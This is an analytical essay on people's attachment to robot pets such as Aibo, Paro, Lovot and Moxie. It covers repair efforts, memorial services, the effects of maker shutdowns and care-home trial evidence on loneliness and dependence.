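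Some owners seem to become strongly attached and stay attached for years, but nobody knows yet whether they are a tenth of buyers or most of them.

### Knowing that it is a machine

The studies are more informative about what attached owners believe. In 2004 The Christian Science Monitor interviewed an owner named Boutchia, who had an older Aibo called Lila and two newer, more expressive ones. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," Boutchia said, but described being protective of the robots and feeling guilty about playing with the newer two, despite knowing that Lila didn't care.

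Little in the research suggests that people like Boutchia are confused about what they own. Forum members discussed Aibo's technology more often than its feelings. The student with the motherly instinct knew that Eilik's distress was artificial. Even among the preschoolers, only a quarter considered Aibo alive, and nearly as many considered a stuffed toy alive.

Researchers disagree about what is going on instead. Kahn and colleagues suggest in their preschool paper that robots like Aibo may belong to a new category that neither "alive" nor "not alive" describes well. They compare the question to asking whether something orange is red or yellow. But they also offer a more ordinary comparison, to a person who cries when a tow truck takes an old car to the junkyard. They see this as a secondhand kind of caring that depends on the owner projecting a personality onto the car.

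For adult owners, the comparison with a car seems better. It explains how Boutchia could feel guilty without believing anything strange about robots, and it doesn't require a new category of being. But a car doesn't come to the door or whimper when its owner leaves. Aibo's owners supply much of its personality themselves, though Sony's software constantly encourages them to do so.

In either case, correcting false beliefs won't do much to weaken owners' attachment, because most attached owners don't seem to hold any. Boutchia, for example, felt guilty about Lila despite knowing that Lila was a machine. A reminder of that fact might help a small child or a person with dementia.

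## What happens to owners when the maker withdraws support?

After Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006, owners could still send faulty robots to the company's repair service, the AIBO Clinic. Sony closed the clinic in March 2014, according to *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015), and owners then had to look for help elsewhere.

Sony stopped repairing Aibos in March 2014, according to Electronic Design's *Aibo robot dog owners seek repair services* (2015), which cites The Wall Street Journal, and Gizmodo, which cites The New York Times. Satō writes in *Remembering AIBO* that Sony no longer had the spare parts. White and Katsuno write that repairs ended in 2006, along with production, but this is almost certainly a slip.

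Sony stopped repairing the old Aibos in March 2014, when even the newest were about eight years old. That is a long time to keep repairing a consumer gadget, and Sony would deserve harsher judgment if it had stopped in 2006, when some owners had paid about $2,000 for their robot only a few months earlier. But Sony had advertised Aibo as a best friend, and a real dog often lives longer than eight years.

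Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old in Tokyo, had owned her Aibo for about eight years when it stopped moving in May 2014, two months after the clinic closed. "I never thought there was a limit to his life," she told the news agency AFP. She emailed a former Sony employee to ask whether the robot had to die because it couldn't walk. The employee put her in touch with A-Fun, a repair company staffed by former Sony engineers, and two months later she had a working Aibo again.

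Another couple, Yahui and Tatsuo Matsui, met through their Aibos, Ai and Doggy, and gave the robots a place of honour at their wedding reception. By early 2015 Ai and Doggy were 15 and 13 years old and moved slowly and stiffly, and the Matsuis had joined a support group for owners. They could probably have bought a second-hand Aibo in better condition, but it wouldn't have been one of the two at their wedding.

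### A-Fun and the donor robots

Nobuyuki Norimatsu, who had worked at Sony, founded A-Fun to repair products that Sony no longer serviced. He believed that a company should stay responsible for what it sells. He hadn't planned to repair robot dogs, and when the first Aibo owner asked for help, A-Fun had no spare parts, no design drawings and no staff who had worked on the robot, so the repair took four months. News of it spread, and Satō, writing some time after July 2016, reports that the company had repaired 400 Aibos.

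Demand soon exceeded the supply of parts. In February 2015 A-Fun had dozens of robots in its care and more than 180 on the waiting list. Genuine parts came only from other Aibos, so the company bought old ones in online auctions until owners heard about the shortage and began donating robots that were beyond repair. Norimatsu and his colleagues called these "donor bodies".

Staff and customers talked as if A-Fun were a hospital. Owners complained of their robots' "aching joints", and Hiroshi Funabashi, who supervised the work, told Suzuki that "the word 'repair' doesn't fit here". Funabashi tried only to get an old Aibo working as it had before, not to improve it. That makes sense if the customer wants the same robot back, since someone who just wanted a good robot dog might have asked for an upgrade.

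### The services at Kofukuji

A-Fun's staff were reluctant to take apart robots that people had treasured, and wanted to pay their respects first. In January 2015 Bungen Oi, the head priest of Kofukuji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held a memorial service for 17 of them. (A photo caption in Suzuki's article gives 19.)

Oi, who had been a keen radio hobbyist as a boy, adapted the rite over time. At first he decorated the altar with flowers and fruit, as he would for a person. Later he added pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers, which he thought might suit the robots better. At the fourth service, an Aibo programmed by A-Fun's engineers chanted the sutras in his place.

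The anthropologist Daniel White attended the sixth service in April 2018. The robots stood in rows on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, and about fifty people watched. Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, then moved along the rows with prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. He read aloud a prayer he had written, which mentions dynamite, radium and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra. Afterwards A-Fun's employees boxed up the Aibos and sent them to the company's service centre to be used for spare parts.

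White and Katsuno count 109 robots at that service, while Suzuki (2018) counts 114 in *Fido funeral*. Either count brings the total since 2015 to about 800, a figure Burch (2018) also gives in *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*.

White and Katsuno also noticed that A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners. Burch describes the ceremonies as closed to the public, with employees standing in for the robots' "families". Most people who gave up an Aibo seem to have sent it off and stayed at home, though photographs of an altar crowded with robot dogs, each with a tag naming its household, easily suggest a temple full of mourners. Some owners may have lived too far away to come.

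### Why hold a service for a robot?

Some owners plainly grieved. Donated robots often arrived with letters that gave the robots' names and described how they had spent their lives. "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye," one owner wrote, in a letter that Suzuki's 2018 report quotes. Another was relieved that somebody would say a prayer. News stories are likely to quote the more striking letters, so these may not be typical. White and Katsuno write that owners added death to the four stages of growth that Sony had programmed.

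It is harder to infer grief from the ceremony alone because Japanese custom also includes services for objects such as worn-out needles. Those services go back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603, and few would suppose that a seamstress misses a needle as she would miss a dog. Satō explains that these rites let the object's soul depart, so that the owner can dispose of it without lingering attachment. An owner might want that out of grief, or because it feels slightly wrong to throw away something with a face.

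The Aibo services draw on ancient tradition, but they also involve a good deal of recent invention. Oi told White and Katsuno, "You won't see any other priest doing a ceremony like this one!" They also cite scholars who link the growth of popular memorial services in the late twentieth century to temples' need for new income.

White and Katsuno emphasise amusement. They think people at the services enjoy treating a robot as alive while knowing it is a machine, and feel no need to decide which it really is. Oi sang the anthropologists a line from "Lucy in the Sky with Diamonds" to explain why play matters, and in 2015 he had told Suzuki he was "thrilled" by the mismatch between new technology and an old rite. His prayer ends by mentioning the spirit "seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" because the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is a spirit at all.

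Owners could be playful too. Mori said that her Aibo "does pee", cocking its leg with a beautiful tinkling sound, then added that nothing comes out. The email she wrote in the robot's name may also have been half a joke, and she may have been very upset when she wrote it.

White and Katsuno worked mainly with engineers, marketers and priests, which weakens their account. They also rely heavily on Oi, who was conducting the service and had not sent in a robot to be dismantled. They may be right about the mood in the temple but overlook the grief of an owner who cried while packing the robot to send it away.

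A-Fun also had to dismantle donated robots for parts to repair others, and Norimatsu told Suzuki, "We don't take parts before we hold a funeral for them". The promise of a service presumably made it easier for hesitant owners to donate, and press coverage of each service brought in more robots. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the services had contributed to the company's success. The temple also receives donations, as is usual in Japan. Norimatsu and Oi both firmly deny that money is the motive, and Oi has criticised other researchers for misunderstanding the rite in this way.

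The business interest doesn't mean that either man acted in bad faith. Undertakers earn their living from funerals, and nobody takes that as proof that they are insincere or that the families aren't sad. But A-Fun was collecting broken Aibos anyway, and Oi held a service whenever about a hundred had piled up. The figure of 800 is therefore a count of the robots that A-Fun had available for parts, and a poor measure of how many people were in mourning.

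Owners' efforts to get their Aibos repaired are better evidence of attachment than the funerals. They tracked down former Sony engineers and waited months for them to fix an obsolete robot. People go to similar trouble over old cars and cameras, so this doesn't show that owners loved Aibo as they would a dog, but it does show that they wanted that particular robot back.

### Sony's second withdrawal

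Norimatsu believes that the services, and the publicity they attracted, helped persuade Sony to revive Aibo in 2018. The revival did little for owners of the earlier models, which Sony still did not repair. Suzuki reports that publicity about the revival prompted many of these owners to look for a repairer or donate a robot that could not be fixed.

On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling the current Aibo model in Japan once stocks ran out. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) gives the reason as a "review" of the company's future business. According to TMTPost's *索尼宣布在日本停售人工智能机器狗aibo ERS-1000*, Sony said it would continue supporting the model by maintaining both cloud plans, its care-support service, repairs, the smartphone app, and sales of parts and accessories.

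CP24 reported at the time that sales would continue in the United States, the only other country where Sony was selling the robot. When AFP asked about a successor, Sony replied that "the aibo business will continue" but gave no details. Five months later, on 27 November, ABC News published an Associated Press report that Aibo robots were sold out and no longer in production.

Some fans took the June announcement hard, although their robots still worked. Yachi, a user of the social network X, described being "in a daze" ever since and having to be careful not to let overthinking disrupt daily life. Another user, Daiyamondo, asked Sony to make the next one half the size and shaped like a cat. AFP chose both posts, so they don't show which reaction was more common.

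Yachi had some reason to worry about the future. According to *Warranty card and follow-up services*, Sony's guide for owners in Japan, the company keeps essential repair parts for seven years after it discontinues the product and offers repairs only during that period. If Sony counts from 2026, repairs would end around 2033. Those seven years would be slightly less than the eight that the last owners of the old models got.

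The seven-year promise covers parts, but the current Aibo also needs a cloud service. Sony offered automatic updates for "years to come" at its launch, according to the repair-guide publisher iFixit, though that phrase commits Sony to very little.

#### New homes for old robots

Sony rehomes donated Aibos through a "foster parent" programme. According to The Asia Business Daily, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Sony planned to take in Aibos whose owners had died or had neglected them and offer them at well below the price of a new one, with priority for children's wards, nursing homes and similar places. JST's *Sony's robot "aibo" provides effective emotional healing for hospitalized patients* (2024) describes an earlier project in which Sony and the company M3 supplied 100 Aibos to medical institutions free of charge, from 2021 to March 2024.

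The programme offers a little evidence about owners whom researchers rarely reach. Sony evidently expected to find neglected Aibos as well as ones whose owners had died, so some buyers of the current model must have lost interest in it, though nobody outside the company knows how many.

Sony wipes an Aibo's data before passing the robot on, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts ‘foster parent’ program for Aibo*. Sony's *Transferring aibo* also tells owners to reset the robot before giving it directly to someone else, and says that its basic cloud plan cannot be transferred to the new owner.

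Erasing an Aibo's memory before donating it makes sense for privacy, because the robot takes photographs and learns the layout of a home. But the hospital then receives a robot without the history that made it different from other Aibos. Yoshiyuki Katsuno's comparison with sending off a child fails here, because a child keeps their memories after leaving home.

### When the servers close

The old Aibos failed one at a time over many years. Other companion robots have stopped working at almost the same time because they relied on servers that their makers could no longer run. One was Jibo, the talking tabletop robot that researchers tried out with college students. Its servers closed after its maker failed commercially.

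*I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people who mourned Jibo on social media while fully accepting that it was artificial. Users of companion chatbots have grieved similarly after losing access to them. But the research on Jibo also covers people who mourned Opportunity, the NASA rover that stopped responding on Mars. They had not owned Opportunity or lived with it, and nobody had designed it to be a companion. A sad post about a robot is therefore not enough to show the kind of attachment Mori had.

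#### The children who lost Moxie

Moxie is a more troubling case because its users were children. The robot is about a foot tall, with large eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. The American company Embodied sold it to help children practise skills such as taking turns, making eye contact and managing their emotions. Tens of thousands of families in the United States used one.

In December 2024 Embodied announced it was closing. The company sent parents a letter to help them explain the news, and videos soon appeared online of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

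In August 2025 Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for such videos. Of the 280 results, 11 were separate videos that dealt directly with the shutdown. They edited four clips of children in distress into a four-minute film and showed it to 72 American adults, recruited through a paid survey site with quotas for gender, politics and whether people had children. The participants answered open questions about who was responsible for the children's suffering, what could have prevented it, and whether a robot's service should have to continue after its maker closes.

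Participants most often held the company responsible, but they also blamed developers, marketers, parents and the government. Many were annoyed that the robot depended on a server at all. One said it was "insane" to have coded a companion robot "to more or less simulate death". Others thought parents should have limited their children's time with Moxie or arranged for them to play with other children.

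Democrats tended to blame the company and favour government action. Republicans put more weight on parents, and independents split the blame between the two. People with children focused on how to help a child through the loss, for example with counselling or a gradual phase-out, while those without children were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot.

Almost equal numbers of people supported and opposed requiring the service to continue, and a substantial share were unsure. Supporters suggested a final software update that would let Moxie do basic things offline, a fee of perhaps $10 a month, or releasing the code so families could run their own servers. Opponents pointed out that a bankrupt company can't pay for servers. Some also thought keeping Moxie going would prolong an unhealthy attachment, or that children have to learn to cope with loss.

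The study tells us more about how adults assign blame after watching children cry than about the children themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey any of the affected families, partly to avoid harming grieving children. They picked the clips for distress, so the clips can't show how common distress was, and a child who wasn't upset would probably not have been in a video at all. The comparisons between political groups rest on a few dozen people per group at most, so they are better read as suggestions than as findings about American voters.

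Yang and colleagues' survey can't test the claim in their introduction that the trauma is "profoundly more severe for children" than for adults who lose an AI companion, though the claim may be true. To test it, they would have needed to assess the children and some comparable adults, and ideally to know how both groups were doing before the shutdown.

#### Keeping Moxie running

A project called OpenMoxie offered families a way to restore Moxie's basic functions by connecting the robot to a server they ran themselves. Yang and colleagues describe OpenMoxie as Embodied's project in one passage and as a community-led project in another.

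They are scathing about OpenMoxie as a remedy and regard it as damage control by Embodied, because it came with little notice or support and demanded technical skills that most parents don't have. That seems a fair description of what a typical family faced. But OpenMoxie also shows that the robot's complete reliance on Embodied's servers was a design decision. Volunteers and a failing company managed to produce a clumsy alternative at the end, so a healthy company could have prepared a better one years earlier.

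It is unclear how many families got OpenMoxie to work, or whether the children recognised the restored robot as their old friend. A robot that looks the same but answers differently might comfort some children and upset others.

### Why a connected robot leaves its owner more exposed

The three cases differ in what the robot needs from its maker and in who else can supply it.

| | Aibo, 1999–2006 models | Aibo, 2018 model | Moxie |
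|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from its maker | Spare parts | Spare parts and a cloud service | Above all, a cloud service |
| What happens if the maker stops | Each robot runs until something breaks | It can no longer develop or back up its memories | Normal functions stop for everyone |
| Who else could help | A repairer with donor parts | A repairer, but only with the body | Someone able to run a server |

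Owners of early Aibos could make their robots last longer by leaving them switched off, as Paul Wallingford did with his four, because this reduced wear. It would not have helped Moxie owners, since every Moxie would lose its server on the same day, however little it had been used.

A-Fun could make one working Aibo out of several broken ones, and it managed the first repair without a design drawing. But parts from broken Moxies can't replace the software that ran on Embodied's servers. An independent repairer needs the company to release that software or has to write a substitute.

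The current Aibo depends partly on Sony's cloud service. Sony says in *Getting to know aibo* that an owner needs a subscription to the basic cloud plan to "raise" the robot. The plan also delivers software updates. If the service ended, an Aibo might well still walk and bark, but it is uncertain how much of its ordinary behaviour would survive. It would stop developing, and its owner could lose the record of its life so far, since Sony accepts no liability for lost data.

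A present-day owner could have an Aibo whose body works perfectly but which has lost the things that made it her Aibo. No owner lost an Aibo in this way when Sony ended repairs in 2014.

Cloud backups protect owners from some losses because they can survive an accident to the robot, whereas the early Aibo's memory stick could be damaged or lost. Subscriptions also give Sony a reason to keep the service running while enough people pay. Sony has many other sources of income, while Embodied had run out of money. The immediate risk for Sony's customers is a change in the company's strategy, which led it to end the original Aibo line.

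When a robot keeps working, the family decides when the relationship ends. Yang and colleagues cite a study that followed 19 families with educational reading robots for four years. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it, and went on charging it, displaying it and finding it a place in new household routines. Owners of a cloud-dependent robot may not get the chance to let a bond fade this way.

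### What grief proves

Grief is good evidence of a bond, and better evidence than forum posts or 45-minute play sessions. Mori's email and the letters to A-Fun show that at least some people were attached to a robot that could barely talk.

It is unclear how many owners grieved. The roughly 800 Aibos at Kofukuji are about 0.5 per cent of the 150,000 that Sony sold. That probably understates the share of owners who grieved, because many lived abroad, had never heard of A-Fun, or preferred to keep a broken robot on a shelf. But it could also include people who were just clearing out a cupboard and liked the idea of their old Aibo being useful. There is no comparable figure for Moxie, only a handful of videos from among tens of thousands of households.

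Grief also doesn't show that the bond was bad for the person. People are heartbroken when a dog dies, but hardly anyone concludes that breeders should produce less lovable dogs. One parent in the Moxie survey said, "It's just like a pet. Loss is a part of life". But a dog's death is eventually unavoidable, whereas Embodied could have given Moxie an offline mode. A parent can accept that children have to learn about loss and still object to a company causing a loss it could have avoided.

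Whether the distress lasts is the hardest thing to judge, because reporters and researchers have mostly seen owners soon after the bad news. Mori's distress ended happily after two months, but no study seems to have followed people whose Aibos stayed broken. Yang and colleagues recommend interviewing Moxie's families once enough time has passed. Until somebody does, the videos can't distinguish a child who cried for an evening from one who was still asking for Moxie six months later.

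## Do robot pets leave people better off, or dependent?

Grief shows that a robot mattered to its owner, but not whether it left the owner better off. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who have a robot pet with similar people who don't. They have mostly done this in care homes, with residents who hadn't chosen the robot and met it for a few minutes at a time. The trials largely leave out people who buy a robot dog for themselves and live with it for years.

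### Aibo against a living dog

In the best-known trial of Aibo, reported in *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared the robot with Sparky, a gentle, medium-sized mongrel. They divided nursing-home residents into three groups. Sparky visited one group for 30 minutes a week, Aibo visited another, and the third had no visits. Marian Banks brought the dog or robot to each resident's room and put it near them. The residents answered questions about loneliness at the start and after seven weeks. The second time, they also answered questions about their attachment to the dog or robot.

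Loneliness fell in both visited groups compared with the group that had no visits, and the dog and the robot did about equally well. *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness* (Choi and Lee, 2021) gives average general attachment scores of 23.1 for Aibo and 25.5 for Sparky, the dog, a difference small enough to be chance. Aibo scored clearly lower only on questions about animal rights and welfare, which make little sense for a robot.

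Accounts of the trial differ on how many residents took part. Choi and Lee report 38, of whom 12 saw Aibo, 13 saw Sparky and 13 saw neither. *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (Medical Xpress, 2008), a reprint of the university's announcement, also gives 38, in three homes. The number is 42 in two later reviews, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) and *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* (Orr, Abbott and colleagues, 2023). Perhaps 42 people started and 38 finished, though that is a guess.

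The reviewers also list the trial as randomised, while the university says only that the researchers "divided" the residents. Neither point is clear from the abstract. Randomisation matters because staff, if left to choose, may well give the robot to the people most likely to enjoy it.

Each group had about a dozen people, and a trial that small would usually miss even a fairly large difference between Aibo and a dog. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that Aibo was as good as a dog.

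A more serious problem is that Marian Banks brought Aibo to the residents, while the group without visits saw neither her nor the robot. Sara Kiesler, a professor of human-computer interaction who wasn't involved in the study, said in an Associated Press report carried by Dawn that the human visitor might have reduced the loneliness.

One of the trial's results fits Kiesler's suspicion. Banks and colleagues found no correlation between how attached residents were and how much their loneliness fell, and concluded that the visits didn't work through attachment. If they are right, a less lovable robot might have helped just as much, and limits on engineered affection would do these residents little harm. But a correlation has to be strong to show up among 25 people, so attachment may have played some part.

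Abbott and colleagues also note that Aibo stayed in a cradle during visits, so it could wag its tail and respond but not walk up to anyone. Some residents and staff were reluctant to interact with it at first, but this resistance "largely dissipated" as people got used to the robot, the researchers write in a passage quoted by Hitti (2008).

### Paro with and without its batteries

Researchers have tested Paro, the robot seal, far more than Aibo. Of the 19 studies that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, 15 used Paro and one used Aibo. Claims that robot pets help people in care homes therefore rest mostly on studies of Paro.

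The largest trial took place in Queensland, Australia. Wendy Moyle and colleagues recruited 415 people with dementia from 28 care facilities for *Use of a robotic seal as a therapeutic tool to improve dementia symptoms* (2017). One group spent 15 minutes with Paro three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Another spent the same time with a Paro that had its robotic features disabled, so it was just a plush toy. The third group received its usual care.

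This design deals with much of Kiesler's objection. A research assistant followed a script to hand over the seal, then left the resident alone with it. Residents therefore had the same small amount of human company with either seal, so any difference in the seals' effects should be due to the robotics.

Abbott and colleagues report that residents talked to and touched the working Paro more than the toy. This is good evidence that the engineering adds something beyond soft fur and big eyes, at least for people with dementia. By contrast, the preschoolers petted and hugged a stuffed dog as often as they did Aibo, though the comparison is imperfect because Paro is furry and Aibo is hard plastic.

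The benefit of the extra engagement to residents is less clear. The trial found no significant effect on anxiety, and further papers from it found no effect on sleep and no significant change in medication. When Abbott and colleagues combined its results with those of a Norwegian trial, Paro reduced agitation, but the comparison was with usual care, so the residents might have been calmer because they had something soft to hold.

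Smaller trials also compared robots with toys. In Denmark, 100 residents had visits from a living dog, the robot Paro or a soft toy cat. The dog and Paro prompted more touching, eye contact and talk than the toy, but Paro had no effect on depression or sleep. In an American pilot study, nine women with dementia spent ten minutes with a robotic cat and ten with a plush one, with no significant difference in agitation or engagement.

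*Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review of robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, describes a much longer study. Thirty residents with dementia had occasional 15-minute sessions with either Paro or a stuffed lion over 18 months. They talked more to Paro than to the lion, and the researchers reported less loneliness in the Paro group. Residents in both groups interacted more with staff, which suggests that a stuffed lion can also encourage conversation.

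### How to read the pooled results

Abbott and colleagues combined the results of trials that had measured the same thing. To make scores from different questionnaires comparable, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores normally vary. In this table, a minus sign means people with a robot did better than those without.

| Outcome | Trials combined | Average effect | 95% interval |
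|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 2 | −0.32 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Loneliness | 2 | −0.51 | −1.24 to 0.22 |
| Depression | 4 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.39 |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The best single estimate for loneliness is a reduction of about half a standard deviation. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the average resident with a robot would be less lonely than about 70% of residents without one, which would be a worthwhile benefit.

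But the data are also consistent with much better and much worse results. The interval runs from the average resident with a robot being less lonely than 89% of those without one to being lonelier than 59% of them. Because the interval includes zero, the trials can't rule out that the robots made no difference, but they don't show that the robots failed either. Most of the interval is on the side of a benefit.

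The two loneliness trials were Banks's trial of Aibo and a New Zealand trial of Paro by Robinson and colleagues, *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013). Each found a significant reduction in loneliness on its own. The combined estimate is less certain because the reviewers' method allows for robots helping more in some settings than others, and two small trials can't show how much the benefit varies.

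The depression result is more discouraging. The estimated effect, from four trials, is close to zero, so a large benefit is unlikely. The reviewers also found no clear effect on quality of life. Even the agitation result is modest. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, another review, covers five controlled trials of pet robots for agitation. Three found small reductions and two found no significant difference.

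Staff and relatives often reported more benefit than these numbers show. They told interviewers that residents with robots were less lonely, calmer and happier, and one relative said her mother had a smile "as wide as the Great Australian Bite". They might have noticed real pleasure that questionnaires about depression miss. They might also have remembered the delighted residents better than the ones who ignored the seal. Both seem likely, and the reviewers recommend that future trials measure comfort and pleasure.

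### Robot pets at home

An older person who keeps a cheap robot pet at home has an experience closer to an Aibo owner's. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a review, found only one study that had measured loneliness with a questionnaire. The participants, older people without dementia, were less lonely after a month with a robot pet and still less lonely after two. Their mental well-being, resilience and sense of purpose also improved, but their physical well-being did not.

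Two months of living with a robot cat provides better evidence than weekly visits. But comparing people's loneliness before and after can mislead, because people often join a loneliness study when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better anyway. Getting a letter from researchers and a robot cat in the mail may also cheer someone up for a while, regardless of what the robot can do.

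Evidence on Lovot, the huggable robot on wheels, is much thinner. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024) lent a Lovot for a week to each of five women in Singapore, aged 66 to 72, who lived alone in flats above a centre for older people. In interviews of 15 to 25 minutes afterwards, the women described caring for the robot, often as if it were a child, and said they found its presence comforting and preferred it to a pet.

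The study by Tan and colleagues is too small and short to support its conclusion that social robots can help relieve loneliness. The women had the robot for only seven days, when it was still a novelty, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also excluded people with dementia or depression. Still, women who had raised children and grandchildren enjoyed looking after a robot, which is useful to know because critics sometimes assume that older people would find this demeaning.

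### Newer results

The most direct recent comparison of Aibo with real dogs is less favorable to Aibo than the 2008 trial. In *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave 19 female students in Alabama 12 sessions with a Labrador over one month and 12 with the current Aibo over another, in random order. They measured the bonding-related hormone oxytocin in the students' urine and asked about attachment using an adapted pet-owner questionnaire.

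Oxytocin rose during sessions with the dogs and fell during sessions with Aibo. The students also reported stronger attachment to the dogs and rated them as better companions. Every student met both, so differences between people matter less here than in Banks's trial, and the results are better evidence that dogs have an advantage over Aibo.

The study by Klumpe and colleagues isn't evidence that Aibo is bad for people. It didn't include a month without a companion, so it can't show whether Aibo was better than no companion. A fall in oxytocin is also hard to interpret, since people who stroked Paro in an earlier experiment had less oxytocin and less pain. The students met the robot in a stall for course credit, which is quite unlike the experience of long-term owners, who chose an Aibo and took it home.

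*Child-robot bonding as a safe haven*, a 2026 study, tested whether children turn to a robot under stress. Nozawa, Vincze and colleagues placed robots in family homes for seven days, then recorded children's heart activity while they were apart from their mothers and when they were reunited. The children touched the robot more during the separation, which suggests they were using it for comfort, though a favourite blanket might have worked equally well.

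Robot pets should also be compared with other ways of helping lonely people. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 79 studies of people aged 60 and over who lived outside care homes. Approaches without technology, especially group activities such as choirs and social programmes, tended to work better than technological ones. Combining the two also looked promising.

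That comparison is rough, partly because all 24 randomised trials in the review had a high risk of bias. Participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own loneliness, so hopeful people could easily report an improvement. Robot-pet trials have the same weakness. In the review, 49 of the 79 studies reported significant improvements, from interventions as varied as meditation classes, board games and letters from nursing students. If most things researchers try seem to reduce loneliness, a fall in loneliness after an Aibo visit is not very impressive. But a housebound person may not be able to join a choir, and without a robot she may have no company.

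### Harm that researchers have seen and harm that people fear

Researchers have seen robot pets upset some residents, though they have rarely counted how many. Staff in the Queensland trial described a woman who became "quite aggressive" when handed the robot seal Paro, and some thought its cries could make residents more agitated. Moyle and colleagues concluded that pressing a robot on uninterested residents can also agitate them. Because these harms come from giving people a robot they don't want, a rule against lovable robots would do little to prevent them, and it would help more to ask residents first and remove the robot if they dislike it.

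Abbott and colleagues cite two studies in which some residents became excessively attached to a robot, which harmed them and their relationships with other residents. This is the closest finding in the care-home research to the harm that critics of engineered affection predict. Having to share the robots may have been part of the problem. Staff suggested getting more of them, but Paro, the robot seal, was too expensive. A resident who won't give up a home's only Paro may be badly dependent on it or may just not want to take turns.

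The trials didn't test most of the other supposed harms. Abbott and colleagues set out to collect data on adverse events, but reported no trial results under that heading. Their list of what each of nine randomised trials measured includes agitation, mood, sleep and medication, but not distress after the robot is taken away, time with relatives, or staffing.

#### Taking the robot away

Some owners were plainly distressed when Sony stopped repairing the old Aibos. Care home residents might likewise be worse off after a trial ends than if they had never met the robot. Abbott and colleagues' combined figures can't show whether this happens, because they use measurements from immediately after the period of robot sessions.

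Dependence on a robot pet is hard to study ethically because a researcher would have to let someone grow attached and then remove the robot. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue strongly against doing this with children, care-home residents and older people who need assistance. They suggest studying interruptions that happen anyway.

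Such interruptions already happen in care homes. In one Finnish study that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, three nursing homes passed Paro between departments, so staff typically had it for a month or two and could then go several months without it. A researcher could have compared residents' mood and sleep before, during and after the months with Paro, without taking the robot from anyone who would otherwise have kept it.

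#### Less time with people

Some evidence counts against the fear that robots will replace human company, at least while the robot is in the room. In Robinson's trial, more residents joined in conversation during Paro sessions than during normal activities or sessions with the home's dog. In two nursing homes, Kidd, Taggart and Turkle compared a working Paro with a switched-off one and with no Paro, and concluded that Paro increased social interaction. A therapist in Australia described a woman who could no longer speak touching her husband's hand as they both stroked the robot seal.

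But staff often led these sessions, and a well-run group activity is meant to get people talking. Critics worry more about what happens when nobody leads them. An American study recorded a resident telling Paro, "My son left me here, I want to go home but I can't". Saying this may have comforted the resident, but Paro can't tell a nurse or phone the son.

Managers could also use evidence that residents bond with robots to justify employing fewer carers, which Khan and Blagrove worry will happen when homes buy robots. Staff have called Paro "very convenient" when residents are agitated, which could mean that it helps them provide good care or lets them do something else. To find out, someone would need to compare staffing and visiting hours before and after homes buy robots.

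#### Neglect and spending

Robot pets could also harm owners by leading them to neglect other needs, such as sleep, meals or medical appointments. The care-home trials are unlikely to reveal such neglect, because staff provide the meals and sessions with the robot usually last only half an hour. Neglect would be more likely among people who live alone with a robot, but the Singapore study was too short to show whether it occurs.

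The trials are even less useful on spending, because the participants didn't buy the robots. An Aibo owner pays for the robot, a subscription and perhaps repairs, while a woman who borrows a Lovot for a trial receives a shopping voucher. A survey of owners' incomes and what they gave up to afford the robot would be more useful than another trial. Without one, it is impossible to say whether overspending is rare or researchers have missed it.

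### What kind of bond do Aibo owners have?

Before asking whether a bond is harmful, it helps to know what sort of bond it is. Khan and Blagrove complain that researchers use "attachment" and "bonding" for almost any warm feeling about a robot, sometimes after a single session. Their 2026 procedure instead asks four questions about a particular person and a particular robot:

1. Does the relationship last, matter to the person, lead them to seek the robot out, and cause distress when something separates them?
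2. Does the person prefer this robot to an equivalent one?
3. Does the robot affect the person's body or emotions, for example by reducing their response to stress?
4. Does the person turn to the robot for safety when threatened, and explore more confidently when it is available?

A relationship counts as an "affective social bond" if the answers to the first three questions are yes, and as an attachment if the answers to the first, second and fourth are yes. This definition of attachment is stricter than the one used so far, which requires only a lasting bond and distress at loss. It comes from research on infants, who run back to a parent when frightened and wander further when the parent is nearby.

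Khan and Blagrove classify the bond of some Aibo owners as an "affiliative preference", which means that the answers to the first two questions are yes and nobody has established the answers to the rest. Their evidence is that owners paid an independent company to repair their own robots when they could have replaced them. This reading is reasonable, but the choice was less clear-cut than their claim that owners turned down newer models implies. Sony sold no new Aibo between 2006 and 2018, so for most of the relevant period the alternative was another old, second-hand robot that might soon need repairs too.

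Aibo owners could still be attached in the strict sense despite the classification, because nobody has tested whether an owner under stress goes to her own Aibo rather than an identical one. The test would be easier with robots than with animals, because a researcher can copy one Aibo's history into another body and see which the owner prefers.

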